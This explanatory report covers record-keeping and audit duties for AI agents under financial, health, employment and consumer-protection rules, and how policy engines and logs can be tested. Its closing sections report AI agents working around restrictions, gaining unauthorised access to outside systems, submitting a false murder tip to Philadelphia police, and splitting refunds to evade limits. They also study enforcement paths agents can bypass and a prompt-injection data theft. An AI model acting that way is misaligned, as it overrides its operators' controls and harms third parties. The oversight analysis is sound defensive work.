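Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is one of the most exact of these rules. It applies to broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. The rule, published as *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, requires firms to keep their main trading and account ledgers for six years, and customer orders and business communications for three. These records must be easily accessible for the first two years.

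A brokerage firm that uses an agent to answer clients' questions must keep copies of the agent's e-mails about the firm's business and "any approvals thereof". If an employee approved a draft before the agent sent it, the firm must keep the approval too. The firm must also keep its compliance manual, with every revision, until three years after it stops using the manual. If the manual refers to limits that exist only in the policy engine, the firm should keep the old versions of those limits for as long as it keeps the manual.

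Reports used to look for unusual activity in customer accounts have a shorter retention period of 18 months. A firm need not store these reports if it can promptly produce them again on request. That option suits a fixed program, but an agent may produce a different report from the same data, so a firm that uses one should store the original.

The rule also covers how firms store electronic records. FINRA's *Rule 17a-4 Amendments* (2022) explains that, before the SEC amended the rule in 2022, firms had to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. They can now instead use a system with a "complete time-stamped audit trail", which tracks changes to a record, not an agent's actions. The system must show every modification and deletion, when it happened and, where applicable, who made it. It must also be able to recreate the original record.

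A hash chain doesn't meet that last condition, because it can reveal that somebody altered an e-mail but can't restore the earlier wording. Deleting a message and leaving only its hash can help a company comply with a GDPR erasure request, but a firm that did this to a required record during the three years would breach Rule 17a-4.

Firms must also have a backup or another way to keep the records available, and must immediately provide any stored record that the regulators' staff request. They must be able to provide it both in a form people can read and in a usable electronic format. An audit trail that only the agent's developers can interpret would be a poor fit for this requirement, even if every entry were intact.

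### What missing messages have cost

From December 2021, US regulators penalised financial firms whose employees discussed business through channels the firms did not record, such as text messages on personal phones. According to the SEC's *Twenty-Six Firms to Pay More Than $390 Million Combined* (2024), 26 firms agreed to pay $392.75 million in one round of settlements. Four paid $50 million each, while Truist's securities businesses, which had reported themselves, paid $5.5 million. The SEC objected that the missing messages deprived it of evidence in its investigations, and it did not need to show that they concealed fraud. It also charged the firms with failing to supervise their staff.

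The SEC (2026) puts its own total at 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal year 2022. Compliance Week's *SEC, CFTC off-channel communications penalties* counts nearly $3.6 billion, including penalties from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives.

The SEC's current leadership thinks these cases were a mistake. Its April 2026 statement says the cases identified no direct harm to investors and reflected a misinterpretation of the law. ThinkAdvisor's *Robust Pipeline of Rules Ahead* (2026) reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, called the use of Rule 17a-4 in such cases a "dragnet".

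Much of the disagreement is about which messages the rule covers. It applies to communications relating to a firm's "business as such". Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* notes that the phrase has been in the rule since 1961 without a definition. The SEC scheduled two record-keeping proposals for October 2026, one to clarify or remove the phrase, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026). The duty will not change unless the SEC adopts a final rule. A firm that loses some harmless messages still breaks the rule, though it probably runs less risk of a large penalty now than it did in 2024.

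The rule plainly covers an agent's e-mail to a client about a trade. Because the phrase is undefined, it is less clear whether the rule also covers the instructions that one agent sends another while they prepare the e-mail. Sidley cites a 2001 SEC release under which a message's content and audience determine whether a firm must keep it. An exchange between two programs may have no human audience, but it could contain the only explanation of why a client received certain advice. The cautious choice is to keep such exchanges for the same three years.

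A policy engine can restrict an agent to channels that the firm records, which removes most of the risk that the agent's messages will go unrecorded. It can't stop an employee from texting a client from a personal phone.

### FINRA's rules on supervision

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. Its Rule 3110 requires each firm to have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (FINRA, 2025) says that FINRA's rules are meant to be technologically neutral and that they continue to apply when firms use generative AI.

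Rule 3110 also requires a qualified supervisor, called a registered principal, to review correspondence under the firm's procedures. The firm must record who reviewed a message, when, and what they did about any problem. Opening a message does not count as reviewing it, so an automatic log that shows only that a supervisor opened one of the agent's e-mails at 10:05 is not sufficient evidence of a review.

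FINRA has been less definite about agents. Its 2025 report lists risks such as agents exceeding the user's authority and multi-step decisions that are hard to trace. It suggests that firms think about how to track an agent's actions, where to involve people and how to restrict what the agent can do. For generative AI in general, it mentions storing prompts and outputs and recording which model version was used and when. These measures are not new requirements, because the report says that firms "may wish to consider" them.

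In January 2026, InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* described some firms' interest in more ambitious uses, such as agents that monitor trading and money-laundering alerts or execute orders with varying amounts of human oversight.

FINRA's next annual report, published on 7 December 2026, is more cautious. The practices FINRA suggests include narrow access to systems, detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and keeping agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems, according to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026). A quarter of FINRA's member firms have told it that they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

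A brokerage firm that used an agent to refund fees, as the invented lender does, would go against the suggestion about payments. That would not automatically break Rule 3110, but a FINRA examiner could reasonably ask why the firm considered its supervision adequate. A complete list of the refunds would not be a sufficient answer. The firm could point to a low refund limit in the policy engine, tests of that limit and regular checks of the refunds by a supervisor.

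### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires EU financial firms to withstand and recover from failures of their computer systems. It covers banks, insurers, payment institutions, investment firms and others listed in Article 2. The invented lender is covered if it is a bank or holds another listed licence. A company that only makes consumer loans is not on the list, although national law may apply similar rules to it.

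The logging duties are in Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2024/1774, which supplies technical detail for DORA. A firm must decide which events to log, how long to keep the logs and how to secure them. The events must include those relating to access, changes to systems, system activity and network traffic. The firm must protect logs against tampering, which Article 12 of the AI Act does not expressly require, and against deletion. It must also detect failures of the logging system and synchronise its clocks. The article doesn't prescribe a hash chain or any other particular method. The firm chooses how many years to keep a log according to the reason for the log and the risks involved.

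DORA also requires firms to record all incidents involving their computer systems and to report major ones. Suppose a hidden instruction in an e-mail causes the lender's agent to send thousands of customers' files to an attacker. Staff discover this at 09:00 on Monday and classify the incident as major at 15:00, using criteria such as the number of customers affected and the data lost. The lender must send its first notification by 19:00, because it is due within four hours of classification and normally within 24 hours of discovery. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notification, and a final report within a month of the intermediate one.

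A good audit trail makes these deadlines easier to meet, since staff can quickly count the files the agent sent. Classifying an event is harder when no attacker is involved. If the agent misreads its instructions and refuses valid refunds, the lender has harmed its customers, but the event may not have compromised the security of the lender's systems, as DORA's definition requires.

A firm meets its duties on outside suppliers mostly through contracts. It remains fully responsible for meeting its obligations when it buys computer services, and it must keep a register of all its contracts for those services. The register would normally include a contract with a company that hosts the agent's model. Each contract must cover matters such as where the supplier processes data, how the firm recovers its data if the supplier fails, and how the supplier helps during an incident. If the service supports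 a critical or important function, the firm also needs rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and a plan for leaving it. A policy engine can stop the agent from calling a supplier that isn't in the register, but the firm has to negotiate audit rights itself.

### Patient records under HIPAA

The Security Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) has required American hospitals to keep logs since 2005. The rule binds most health care providers, health insurers and the contractors that handle patient data for them, known as business associates. A company that runs a hospital's agent and can access patient records is normally a business associate, and the hospital needs a contract with it before sharing the data.

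The audit standard, 45 CFR 164.312(b), requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in information systems that contain or use electronic patient data. Section 164.308 requires regular reviews of records such as audit logs and access reports, so a hospital that collects complete logs but never reviews them doesn't comply.

Memorial Healthcare System, a Florida hospital operator, paid $5.5 million in a 2017 settlement over unmonitored access to patient records. According to the US health department, somebody used the login of a former employee of an affiliated doctor's office to open records daily for a year without detection, affecting 80,000 people. The department said that the operator had failed to review records of system activity regularly, even though it had identified this risk in its own analyses for several years. An AI agent with a login that nobody had disabled could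 open patient records much faster.

Suppose a hospital's agent reads a patient's file to draft a referral letter. The log should at least show that the agent opened the file, and when. The standard doesn't list any fields, so the hospital has to decide whether to record which test results the agent read, what it wrote in the letter, or which doctor asked for it. The doctor's identity is easily lost because, although Section 164.312(a) requires a unique name or number for each user, the log will show only the agent if it opens every file through its own account. The hospital should give each agent a separate account and have the software add the doctor's identifier to every request.

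The rule also doesn't explicitly require the log to be tamper-evident or to contain the agent's prompts. A separate standard requires protecting patient data from improper alteration, and it may well cover prompts and outputs that contain such data.

Section 164.316 of HIPAA's Security Rule requires a hospital to keep its security policies for six years, along with written records of any action, activity or assessment that the rule requires it to document. The period starts when the document is created or when it was last in effect, whichever is later. This requirement clearly covers the hospital's procedure for reviewing logs and its records of required reviews. The six-year period is often applied to audit logs too, but whether every raw log entry is a required document is open to argument. Keeping the entries for six years avoids the argument, though it means holding more sensitive data.

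When patient data leaves the hospital, a more specific record is necessary because section 164.528 lets patients ask for a list of certain disclosures from the previous six years. Each entry must normally give the date, the recipient, a brief description of the data and the purpose. The list doesn't have to include disclosures for treatment, payment or the hospital's ordinary operations, so it could omit the referral letter unless the agent sent it to the wrong person. The hospital therefore needs to be able to find such mistakes, because a log that labels every outgoing letter "treatment" would leave them off the list.

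### Hiring and other decisions about people

California's rules on employment discrimination have explicitly covered automated decisions since 1 October 2025. They apply to employers with at least five employees and cover tools that only assist a human decision, such as an agent that ranks job applicants for a manager. Title 2, section 11013 of the California Code of Regulations requires employers to keep "automated-decision system data" for four years from the date of the record or the personnel action, whichever is later. If someone files a complaint, the employer must keep the relevant records until the complaint is resolved.

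The definition of this data covers data that went into the tool or came out of it, and any data used to develop or customise the tool for that employer. Suppose an employer customises an agent with the CVs of 200 successful employees and then uses it to rank 1,000 applicants. An ordinary audit trail might hold the 1,000 applications and rankings, but the employer must also keep the 200 CVs. If a software supplier did the customising, the contract should give the employer access to that data.

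California's rule, which is already in force, requires employers to keep records for four years, compared with a minimum of six months for logs under the EU AI Act. These records can also be used against the employer. Under the regulations, evidence of testing for bias, or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim, as are the quality, age and results of the tests and what the employer did about the results. If an employer found a large gap between men's and women's rankings and changed nothing, its records would be good evidence for the applicants.

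Colorado passed a broad AI act in 2024 that would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk systems and to assess those systems' effects. Legislators postponed its effective date from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Colorado's new law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. It drops the impact assessments and the general duty to prevent discrimination. Companies will instead have to tell people that they use such a tool, explain its role after an unfavourable decision, and offer a way to correct wrong data and ask for human review. They must also keep compliance records for at least three years. Other discrimination laws continue to apply, so a company that gives every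 notice on time may still be liable for a discriminatory decision.

### How a public promise becomes a duty

A company's statements to customers can also create duties. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC, which enforces it, treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to mislead. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for factual claims about a product before making them.

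In 2020 the FTC applied this to a security feature. It alleged that Zoom, a video-meeting company, had told users since at least 2016 that their meetings were end-to-end encrypted, which should have meant that only participants could access the content. But Zoom held keys that could have given it access too. Zoom settled without a fine, but the order required it to run a security programme and have an outside assessor examine it every two years. FTC orders of this kind usually last 20 years, and breaking one can lead to penalties.

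The same reasoning applies to claims about AI. The FTC alleged that DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer", had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. The company agreed to pay $193,000, and the FTC finalised the order in 2025.

Suppose an American online lender promises on its website that a loan officer reviews every refusal by its AI agent. Even if no other law required the review, customers might choose the lender because of the promise, so the lender has to keep it. A policy engine can hold each refusal until an officer decides, but the promise would be false if the engine ran in log-only mode, or if it failed open for a weekend and 40 refusals went out unreviewed. The audit trail would identify the 40 customers, which would help staff correct the refusals quickly, and the FTC could use it to show that the promise was untrue. If the officers approved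 every refusal without reading the file, the promise could still be deceptive even though the engine worked as designed.

The FTC doesn't have this power over banks, but other regulators enforce similar prohibitions against them. Section 5 doesn't require any specific log or set a retention period. A company needs whatever evidence would show that its claims were true when it made them and remained true while customers relied on them.

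The FTC can demand documents and testimony during an investigation, before it accuses a company of anything. Such a demand can cover the evidence behind a public claim about safeguards, including records of safeguard failures. A company that receives a demand must suspend routine deletion of the records the demand covers.

### The sector rules compared

In the last column of the table, the policy engine and the log are assumed to work correctly. Where neither tool is enough, people still have to agree on a contract, carry out a review or make a decision.

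| Rule | Who is bound | What must be recorded | For how long | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | US broker-dealers | Trades, orders, business communications and their approvals | Three or six years for most records | A log, if its storage meets the rule; an engine can keep agents to recorded channels |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | US broker-dealers | Supervisory procedures; reviews of correspondence | Procedures: until three years after last use | Both help, but neither replaces a supervisor's review |
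| DORA | EU banks, insurers, payment institutions and other listed firms | System events, incidents and supplier contracts | The firm sets the period for logs | A log for events and incidents; neither for contract terms |
| HIPAA Security Rule | US health care providers, health insurers and their contractors | Activity in systems with electronic patient data; required policies and reviews | Six years for required documents; no express period for raw logs | A log, if people examine it; an engine can limit access |
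| California's employment regulations | Employers with five or more employees | Data used in, produced by or used to customise automated decision tools | Four years, or longer after a complaint | A log for inputs and results; neither for a supplier's customisation data |
| Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 | Developers and users of tools that influence important decisions | Records that show compliance | At least three years, from 1 January 2027 | A log for notices and decisions; neither for human review |
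| Section 5 of the FTC Act | Most US businesses, but not banks | No set record; evidence that public claims are true | No set period | An engine, if it carries out the promise; a log as evidence for or against the company |

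## Voluntary standards and what external auditors test

HIPAA's Security Rule and DORA require logs but mostly leave each organisation to decide what goes into them. Voluntary standards are more detailed. Companies usually don't have to follow them, but customers, insurers and courts use them to judge whether a company has been careful.

A bank buying agent software may refuse to sign a contract until the supplier provides an audit report or a certificate. If the contract names a standard, the supplier has a contractual duty to follow it. Insurers ask applicants which security measures they operate, and an applicant that answers wrongly can lose its cover. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a US court to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had stated that administrators needed a second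 proof of identity to log in, but Travelers alleged that only the firewall had this protection. The manufacturer agreed to the cancellation.

Courts treat common practice as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive proof. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

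Some American statutes give standards more weight. Ohio gives companies a defence to certain claims over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as SP 800-53 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, a company that finds its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially follows NIST's guidance on generative AI or another recognised framework.

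### Who issues the standards and who can certify them

These standards consist largely of controls, which are measures that an organisation says it operates and that someone else can test. Some of the standards specify single technical settings, while others give general advice, such as the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

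| Standard | Issuer | Contents | What a company can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-53 | NIST | More than 1,000 security and privacy controls | No certificate, but cloud suppliers to US agencies need an authorisation based on it |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | Broad aims for governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk | No certificate |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies | Requirements for an AI management system | A certificate from an independent body |
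| SOC 2 | AICPA, the American accountants' professional body | Criteria for security and four optional subjects | A report from an accounting firm |
| AI Security Verification Standard | OWASP, a non-profit that works on software security | Requirements that a tester can check one by one | No certificate from OWASP |
| Framework for agentic AI | IMDA | Advice for companies that deploy agents | No certificate |

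### What to log and who may change it

SP 800-53 has the most exact requirements for logs. Its control AU-2 requires an organisation to choose which types of event to log and explain why they are enough for a later investigation. AU-3 requires each entry to record the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the people or programs involved. A log of the lender's refunds could include all of this and still omit the approval, because the organisation decides whether to add further fields.

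The event-log control in ISO/IEC 42001, numbered A.6.2.8, is much shorter. The organisation decides at which stages of a system's life to keep logs, but it must keep them while the system is in use. Neither this control nor SOC 2 lists the fields to log, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is more general still. Its section on measurement includes security assessment, according to a NIST notice in the Federal Register (2026), but a company has to work out the technical details itself. Drafts of OWASP's standard are more concrete. They call for logging details such as the time, user and model version, recording safety filters' decisions, and using software to remove sensitive data before storage. IMDA advises companies to decide first what the monitoring is for, and to prioritise high-risk actions such as payments and database changes.

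Control AU-9 in NIST's SP 800-53 requires logs to be protected against unauthorised access, changes and deletion. NIST's recommended controls add cryptographic protection only for systems whose failure could do severe harm. Auditors' guidance can be stricter. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) cites a manual from ISACA, a professional body for IT auditors, as the source of a check that a system records its actions in tamper-evident logs.

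AC-5 requires separation of duties, so that no single person controls a whole sensitive process. At the lender, the employee who sets the €200 limit should not also approve refunds or administer the log. Agents complicate this control because, unlike people, they can in effect approve their own requests by sending them through one another, according to an industry analysis that Jing quotes. If the lender let a second agent approve the service agent's refunds, the log would show two names, but both agents might run on the same model and accept the same false invoice.

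### Permissions, identity and approval

SP 800-53 also requires software to enforce permissions (AC-3) and to grant no more access than a task needs (AC-6). OWASP applies the same idea to agents. According to Jing, its standard requires application code or a policy engine, not the model, to make access decisions about an agent's actions. A prompt instruction to ask before issuing large refunds would not meet this requirement.

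Neither control works well if several agents share one account. IMDA recommends that each agent have its own identity, linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and that the company record whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular user. Users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. For example, an employee who may approve refunds of up to €500 could not authorise an agent to refund €1,000. IMDA acknowledges that current login systems are poorly suited to agents that work for several people with different permissions, or that create other agents to help them.

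IMDA also suggests human approval before irreversible actions, such as payments. Its framework describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, so the lender's €200 limit is consistent with it. IMDA advises keeping approval requests short, but volunteers in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues approved more harmful actions when they saw less information, so a short request should still contain the facts that would lead somebody to refuse. IMDA recommends regular audits of whether human oversight still works, which few of the other standards spell out for agents.

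### NIST's work on agents in 2026

NIST wrote SP 800-53 for information systems in general, and companies have asked it to explain how the controls apply to agents. In January, NIST requested comments on agent security. *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (Technology Policy Institute, 2026) lists guidance specific to agents, a policy layer with fixed rules, and separate agent identities with narrow login credentials among the most frequent requests in the replies. Anthropic and Microsoft also objected that the government's definitions of a security incident do not fit cases where an agent has permission to act and causes harm.

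In February NIST started a programme on AI agents that covers industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity (ANSI, *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026). A blog series on identity has followed, which includes Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

NIST plans "overlays" that adapt the SP 800-53 controls to particular kinds of system, but it has not yet released the ones for AI agents, which auditors could use most directly. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is to include one for single agents and another for several agents working together. (A September 2026 executive order told US agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".) By late October NIST had released only an annotated outline for predictive AI. Until the agent overlays appear, an auditor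 who applies SP 800-53 to an agent has to decide what each control means for it.

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) partly addresses the complaint about incidents. NSA and CISA are the US agencies for signals intelligence and civilian cybersecurity, respectively. The document's ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that use them. The practices include a monitored gateway for network traffic, automatic enforcement of rules, tests of the monitoring, and partnerships with external auditors.

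The agencies define a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises its operator's policies or safeguards, giving unauthorised payments as an example. If the lender's agent split a €450 refund into three parts on its own initiative to avoid the limit, that could be a control incident. If the agent split it because of hidden instructions in a customer's e-mail, the agencies would count the action as instructed and would not treat it primarily as a control incident. The lender can tell these cases apart only if its log includes what the agent read.

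### Testing the €200 rule

A well-designed control can still fail to operate, so auditors test design and operation separately. This is why SOC 2 reports come in two types. A Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often between three and twelve months.

To test the design of the lender's rule that refunds above €200 need approval, an auditor reads the rule and follows one refund from the customer's message to the bank payment. The auditor also looks for ways to defeat the rule's purpose while obeying its wording, such as making three refunds of €150 to the same customer, and asks who can change the limit, whether employees can approve refunds to themselves, and what happens when the policy engine is down.

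Auditors test the operation of a control differently depending on whether software or a person performs it. A fixed rule treats the same request the same way each time, so an auditor may need only a few trial refunds, for example of €199, €200 and €201. The auditor then checks that nobody changed the rule or its settings without permission during the year. Without this check, a trial in December would miss that somebody had raised the limit to €2,000 for a weekend in May. A few trials are not enough to test the agent itself, because it may respond differently to the same request.

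To test the employees' part, the auditor samples refunds and checks that each was approved before payment, by someone who had authority at the time, for the amount the bank actually paid.

The auditor should draw the sample from the payments, preferably using a statement that comes directly from the bank, and look for the matching entries in the audit trail. A sample drawn from the lender's approvals would miss any refund paid without approval. Some payments with no matching entry will have innocent explanations, such as refunds that employees made by hand while the engine was down. Any that remain unexplained suggest that the log is incomplete.

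A log can lose entries without any intruder or bypass. Jing found that 9.66% of records disappeared without warning when two programs wrote to the same log at once, and 31.32% when eight did. SP 800-53 requires an alert when logging fails (AU-5), but a system cannot send an alert about a loss it does not detect.

An auditor can't use bank records to find refusals missing from the log, since a refused refund produces no payment. The auditor would need another source, such as the customers' chats.

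### What 60 approved refunds prove

Suppose that the lender paid 4,000 refunds above €200 last year. An auditor chooses 60 at random from the bank's records and finds a valid approval for every one. If a share *p* of all the refunds lacked approval, the probability of this result would be about:

(1 − p)⁶⁰

This probability falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 0.049. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 5%, but that could still mean nearly 200 of the 4,000 refunds. If 40 refunds (1%) lacked approval, the auditor would have about a 55% chance of finding none of them.

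| Refunds tested, all approved | Failure rate ruled out at 95% confidence | Unapproved refunds that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Above 11% | About 450 |
| 60 | Above 5% | Nearly 200 |
| 300 | Above 1% | About 40 |

Auditors commonly sample 25 to 60 instances of a control that operates many times a day. Samples of this size can be reasonable as part of an audit that also tests the software and its settings, but they are too small to show that failures are rare.

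One unapproved refund among the 60 would raise the limit from about 5% to 7.7%, but its cause would matter more than the new percentage. If an employee misread the amount, the failure may be isolated, whereas a second refund tool that bypasses the policy engine could have made hundreds of unapproved payments.

The calculation works only if the auditor chooses the 60 refunds at random. If the lender's staff choose them, the calculation supports no conclusion about the other refunds. It also covers only last year, and the lender may have changed its software since.

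### Checking every entry by machine

The €200 rule is structural, so a program can check every logged refund in seconds. This removes the uncertainty of sampling, but only for refunds that are in the log.

Suppose the log has entries for 3,900 of the 4,000 refunds, all with approvals. The program will report no failures, even though the missing 100 could all be unapproved. An auditor should suspect those 100 most, because a tool that bypasses the recorder may well bypass the policy engine too. A random sample of 60 refunds from the bank's list would have about a 78% chance of including at least one of them. The lender should have its program start from the bank's list and report every payment that has no matching log entry.

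Even a complete automated check doesn't test whether employees approve the right requests. An auditor could test this by sending them made-up requests that they should refuse.

### What a certificate shows about one agent

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an outside body examined a company's AI management system and found that it met the standard. Among other things, the company must assign responsibilities, assess risks, carry out internal audits and correct faults. Certificates normally last three years, with checks at least once a year. A company may leave out controls listed in the standard's annex if it gives reasons, and a certificate may cover only one product or office. A lender that relies on a supplier's certificate should check its scope and ask which controls the supplier left out.

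Buscemi and colleagues distinguish checks of an organisation's procedures from tests of a system's behaviour, and describe ISO/IEC 42001 as process-oriented. A certification body can confirm that the lender has a procedure for testing its agent without testing the agent itself. A certified lender could still have the wrong 30-day limit in its policy engine and refuse valid claims, although its management system should make it more likely that someone corrects the limit after a complaint. The certificate proves almost nothing in a dispute about one refund. It is more useful as evidence of whether the lender took reasonable care in general, but it does not give the presumption of conformity that a harmonised European standard can.

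A SOC 2 Type 2 report gives more detail on particular controls because it describes the auditor's tests and lists the exceptions. The company writes its own controls to meet the AICPA's criteria, so one control could be approval of refunds above €200. But the lender is more likely to receive such a report from the company that hosts its policy engine than to commission one. The supplier's report may cover how the engine protects its rules, on the assumption that customers enter the right limits. It may also exclude other companies on which the supplier depends, such as the model provider. An auditor can give a favourable opinion despite some exceptions, so the lender should read the test results too.

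### Compliance mappings from vendors

Some vendors sell agent software with a compliance mapping, a table that matches the product's features to clauses of laws and standards. The same approval record may serve as evidence for SP 800-53, a SOC 2 report and the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight, so a mapping can save a lot of work by helping the lender collect it once. A mapping can also help a small lender that has nobody who knows all these texts, because the vendor has seen what many customers' auditors asked for.

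The vendor has an interest in finding that its product matches the requirements, though, and the match can be loose. *Agentic process evidence*, written by employees of the software company JFrog, describes its record format as aligned with the relevant regulations. But the field for a human reviewer is optional, so a company could follow the format and have no evidence of human oversight. The paper also describes the system's components but does not report on them in operation, so an auditor could assess at most their design.

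An auditor tests the controls the lender has switched on, not everything a mapping says the product can do. A row that matches "audit log" to both the EU AI Act and HIPAA may be correct, but it can leave out that the Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months and HIPAA requires certain documents to be kept for six years. The table also omits duties that the product doesn't address, such as deciding how much risk is acceptable. For agents, any mapping to SP 800-53 is the vendor's own interpretation until NIST publishes its overlays.

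The lender can get part of this help free. NIST, NSA and CISA label many of their practices with the matching part of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, and Buscemi and colleagues divide the EU AI Act's requirements into individual checks, which they describe as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. If the lender does buy a mapping, it should ask the vendor which setting each row depends on, what evidence that setting produces, and what the lender must still do itself. For the row on refund approvals, the vendor should be able to demonstrate that a €250 refund waits for an employee's approval, and the lender should repeat the test on its own system.

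## What policy engines and logs leave undone

A test in which a €250 refund waits for an employee's approval shows that the policy engine works on the route the test took. The agent may be able to issue refunds by other routes, and the test doesn't show whether anybody reads the log or whether the €200 limit is sensible.

### Actions that never reach the engine

How much a policy engine can check depends on where its enforcement point sits. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, such as a tool call sent over the network, a program that the agent starts or a task that it hands to another agent. They then worked out which paths a control covers from each of several positions:

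| Where the check sits | Paths it always checks, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| A gateway in front of remote tools | 1 |
| A gateway that all tool servers sit behind | 3 |
| Inside the program that runs the agent | 5 |
| In the kernel, the core of the operating system | 13 |

Some other paths depend on how engineers connect the parts. Five of the 15 paths bypass every position outside the kernel, so adding more controls at those positions doesn't cover them. Most of the products the researchers classified use the positions with narrower coverage.

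A check in the kernel covers nearly every path but has little information about each action. It can detect that a program opened a file or connected to an address, but not the customer or amount of a refund, so the lender couldn't use it to apply the €200 rule.

The researchers also ran 15 test actions in each arrangement, while a separate sensor recorded what happened on the machine. One arrangement, a gateway plus a check inside the agent's program, examined all seven tool calls and none of the other eight actions. ActPlane, which enforces rules in the kernel, also examined seven of the 15. It missed every tool call and one network connection, because a kernel control covers only the operations its developers chose to monitor. On these figures, the two arrangements together would have covered 14 of the 15 actions, but the researchers did not run them together.

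These tests used only four of the 15 paths, and the results for the rest come from reasoning about the designs. A script chose the actions, so the tests don't measure how often a working agent takes an unchecked path. Toyoda and colleagues also stress that "checked" means only that an action passed through an enforcement point. The engine behind that point may still have the wrong rule.

There is some evidence that agents do stray after a refusal. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its model, Claude, had taken unintended actions on real websites. It attributed most of them to "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Kaptein and colleagues had warned in March that constraints can push an agent towards paths that nobody anticipated. A refused refund in the log may therefore be the start of an incident, and the lender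 should check what the agent did next.

The best way to address the coverage problem is to remove paths instead of trying to check them all. In the guardscope tests, blocking outgoing connections by default stopped both direct network actions, and the sensor confirmed this. The lender's service agent doesn't need to start programs or write files, so engineers can remove those abilities, which eliminates most of the 15 paths. This works much less well for an agent that writes and runs code, because it needs many of the same paths.

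### Agents that nobody registered

An unregistered agent may have no enforcement point. For example, an analyst in the lender's marketing department might connect an agent to the customer database with her own login and ask it to draft a mailing list. The policy engine's dashboard will show that every registered agent followed the rules, but it will not include hers.

The brokerage firms that US regulators fined over missing text messages had a similar problem, because their systems recorded only the approved channels.

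The lender can have the database refuse any software account that isn't in the register of agents. That stops an unregistered agent with its own account, but an agent that uses the analyst's login looks like the analyst. The lender could watch for signs such as thousands of records opened in a minute, or require a second proof of identity that software can't easily supply, though neither is certain to work. Making registration quick also helps, because a three-month wait for permission gives an analyst a reason not to ask for it.

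When an outside service such as the scoring company supplies only logs, the lender can't block what that company's agent does, but its policy engine can still limit the data the lender sends and hold the returned score until somebody has checked it. The lender relies on the contract to govern what the agent does with the data in between.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Even when the software records an action, months may pass before anyone looks at the record. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, filled out a form on a Philadelphia police website and indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder, though it had none. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) explains that the model's assignment was to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out.

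The police learned of the tip from Anthropic on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them. Both organisations had probably held a record of the tip since July.

Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days after notifying the police. It describes four kinds of behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites and accessing data that a site had restricted to paying or authorised users. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact".

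Anthropic found the cases in a review of its models' past activity that began in July, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian news report. The review had started with more dangerous material:

| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gains unauthorised access to an outside system during a cybersecurity test |
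| 18 July | Claude Haiku 4.5 sends the false tip |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses three other intrusions, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts |
| August | Anthropic finds the January intrusion |
| 9 September | Anthropic reports on a wider search, of about 481 million transcripts |
| 7 October | Anthropic tells the Philadelphia police |

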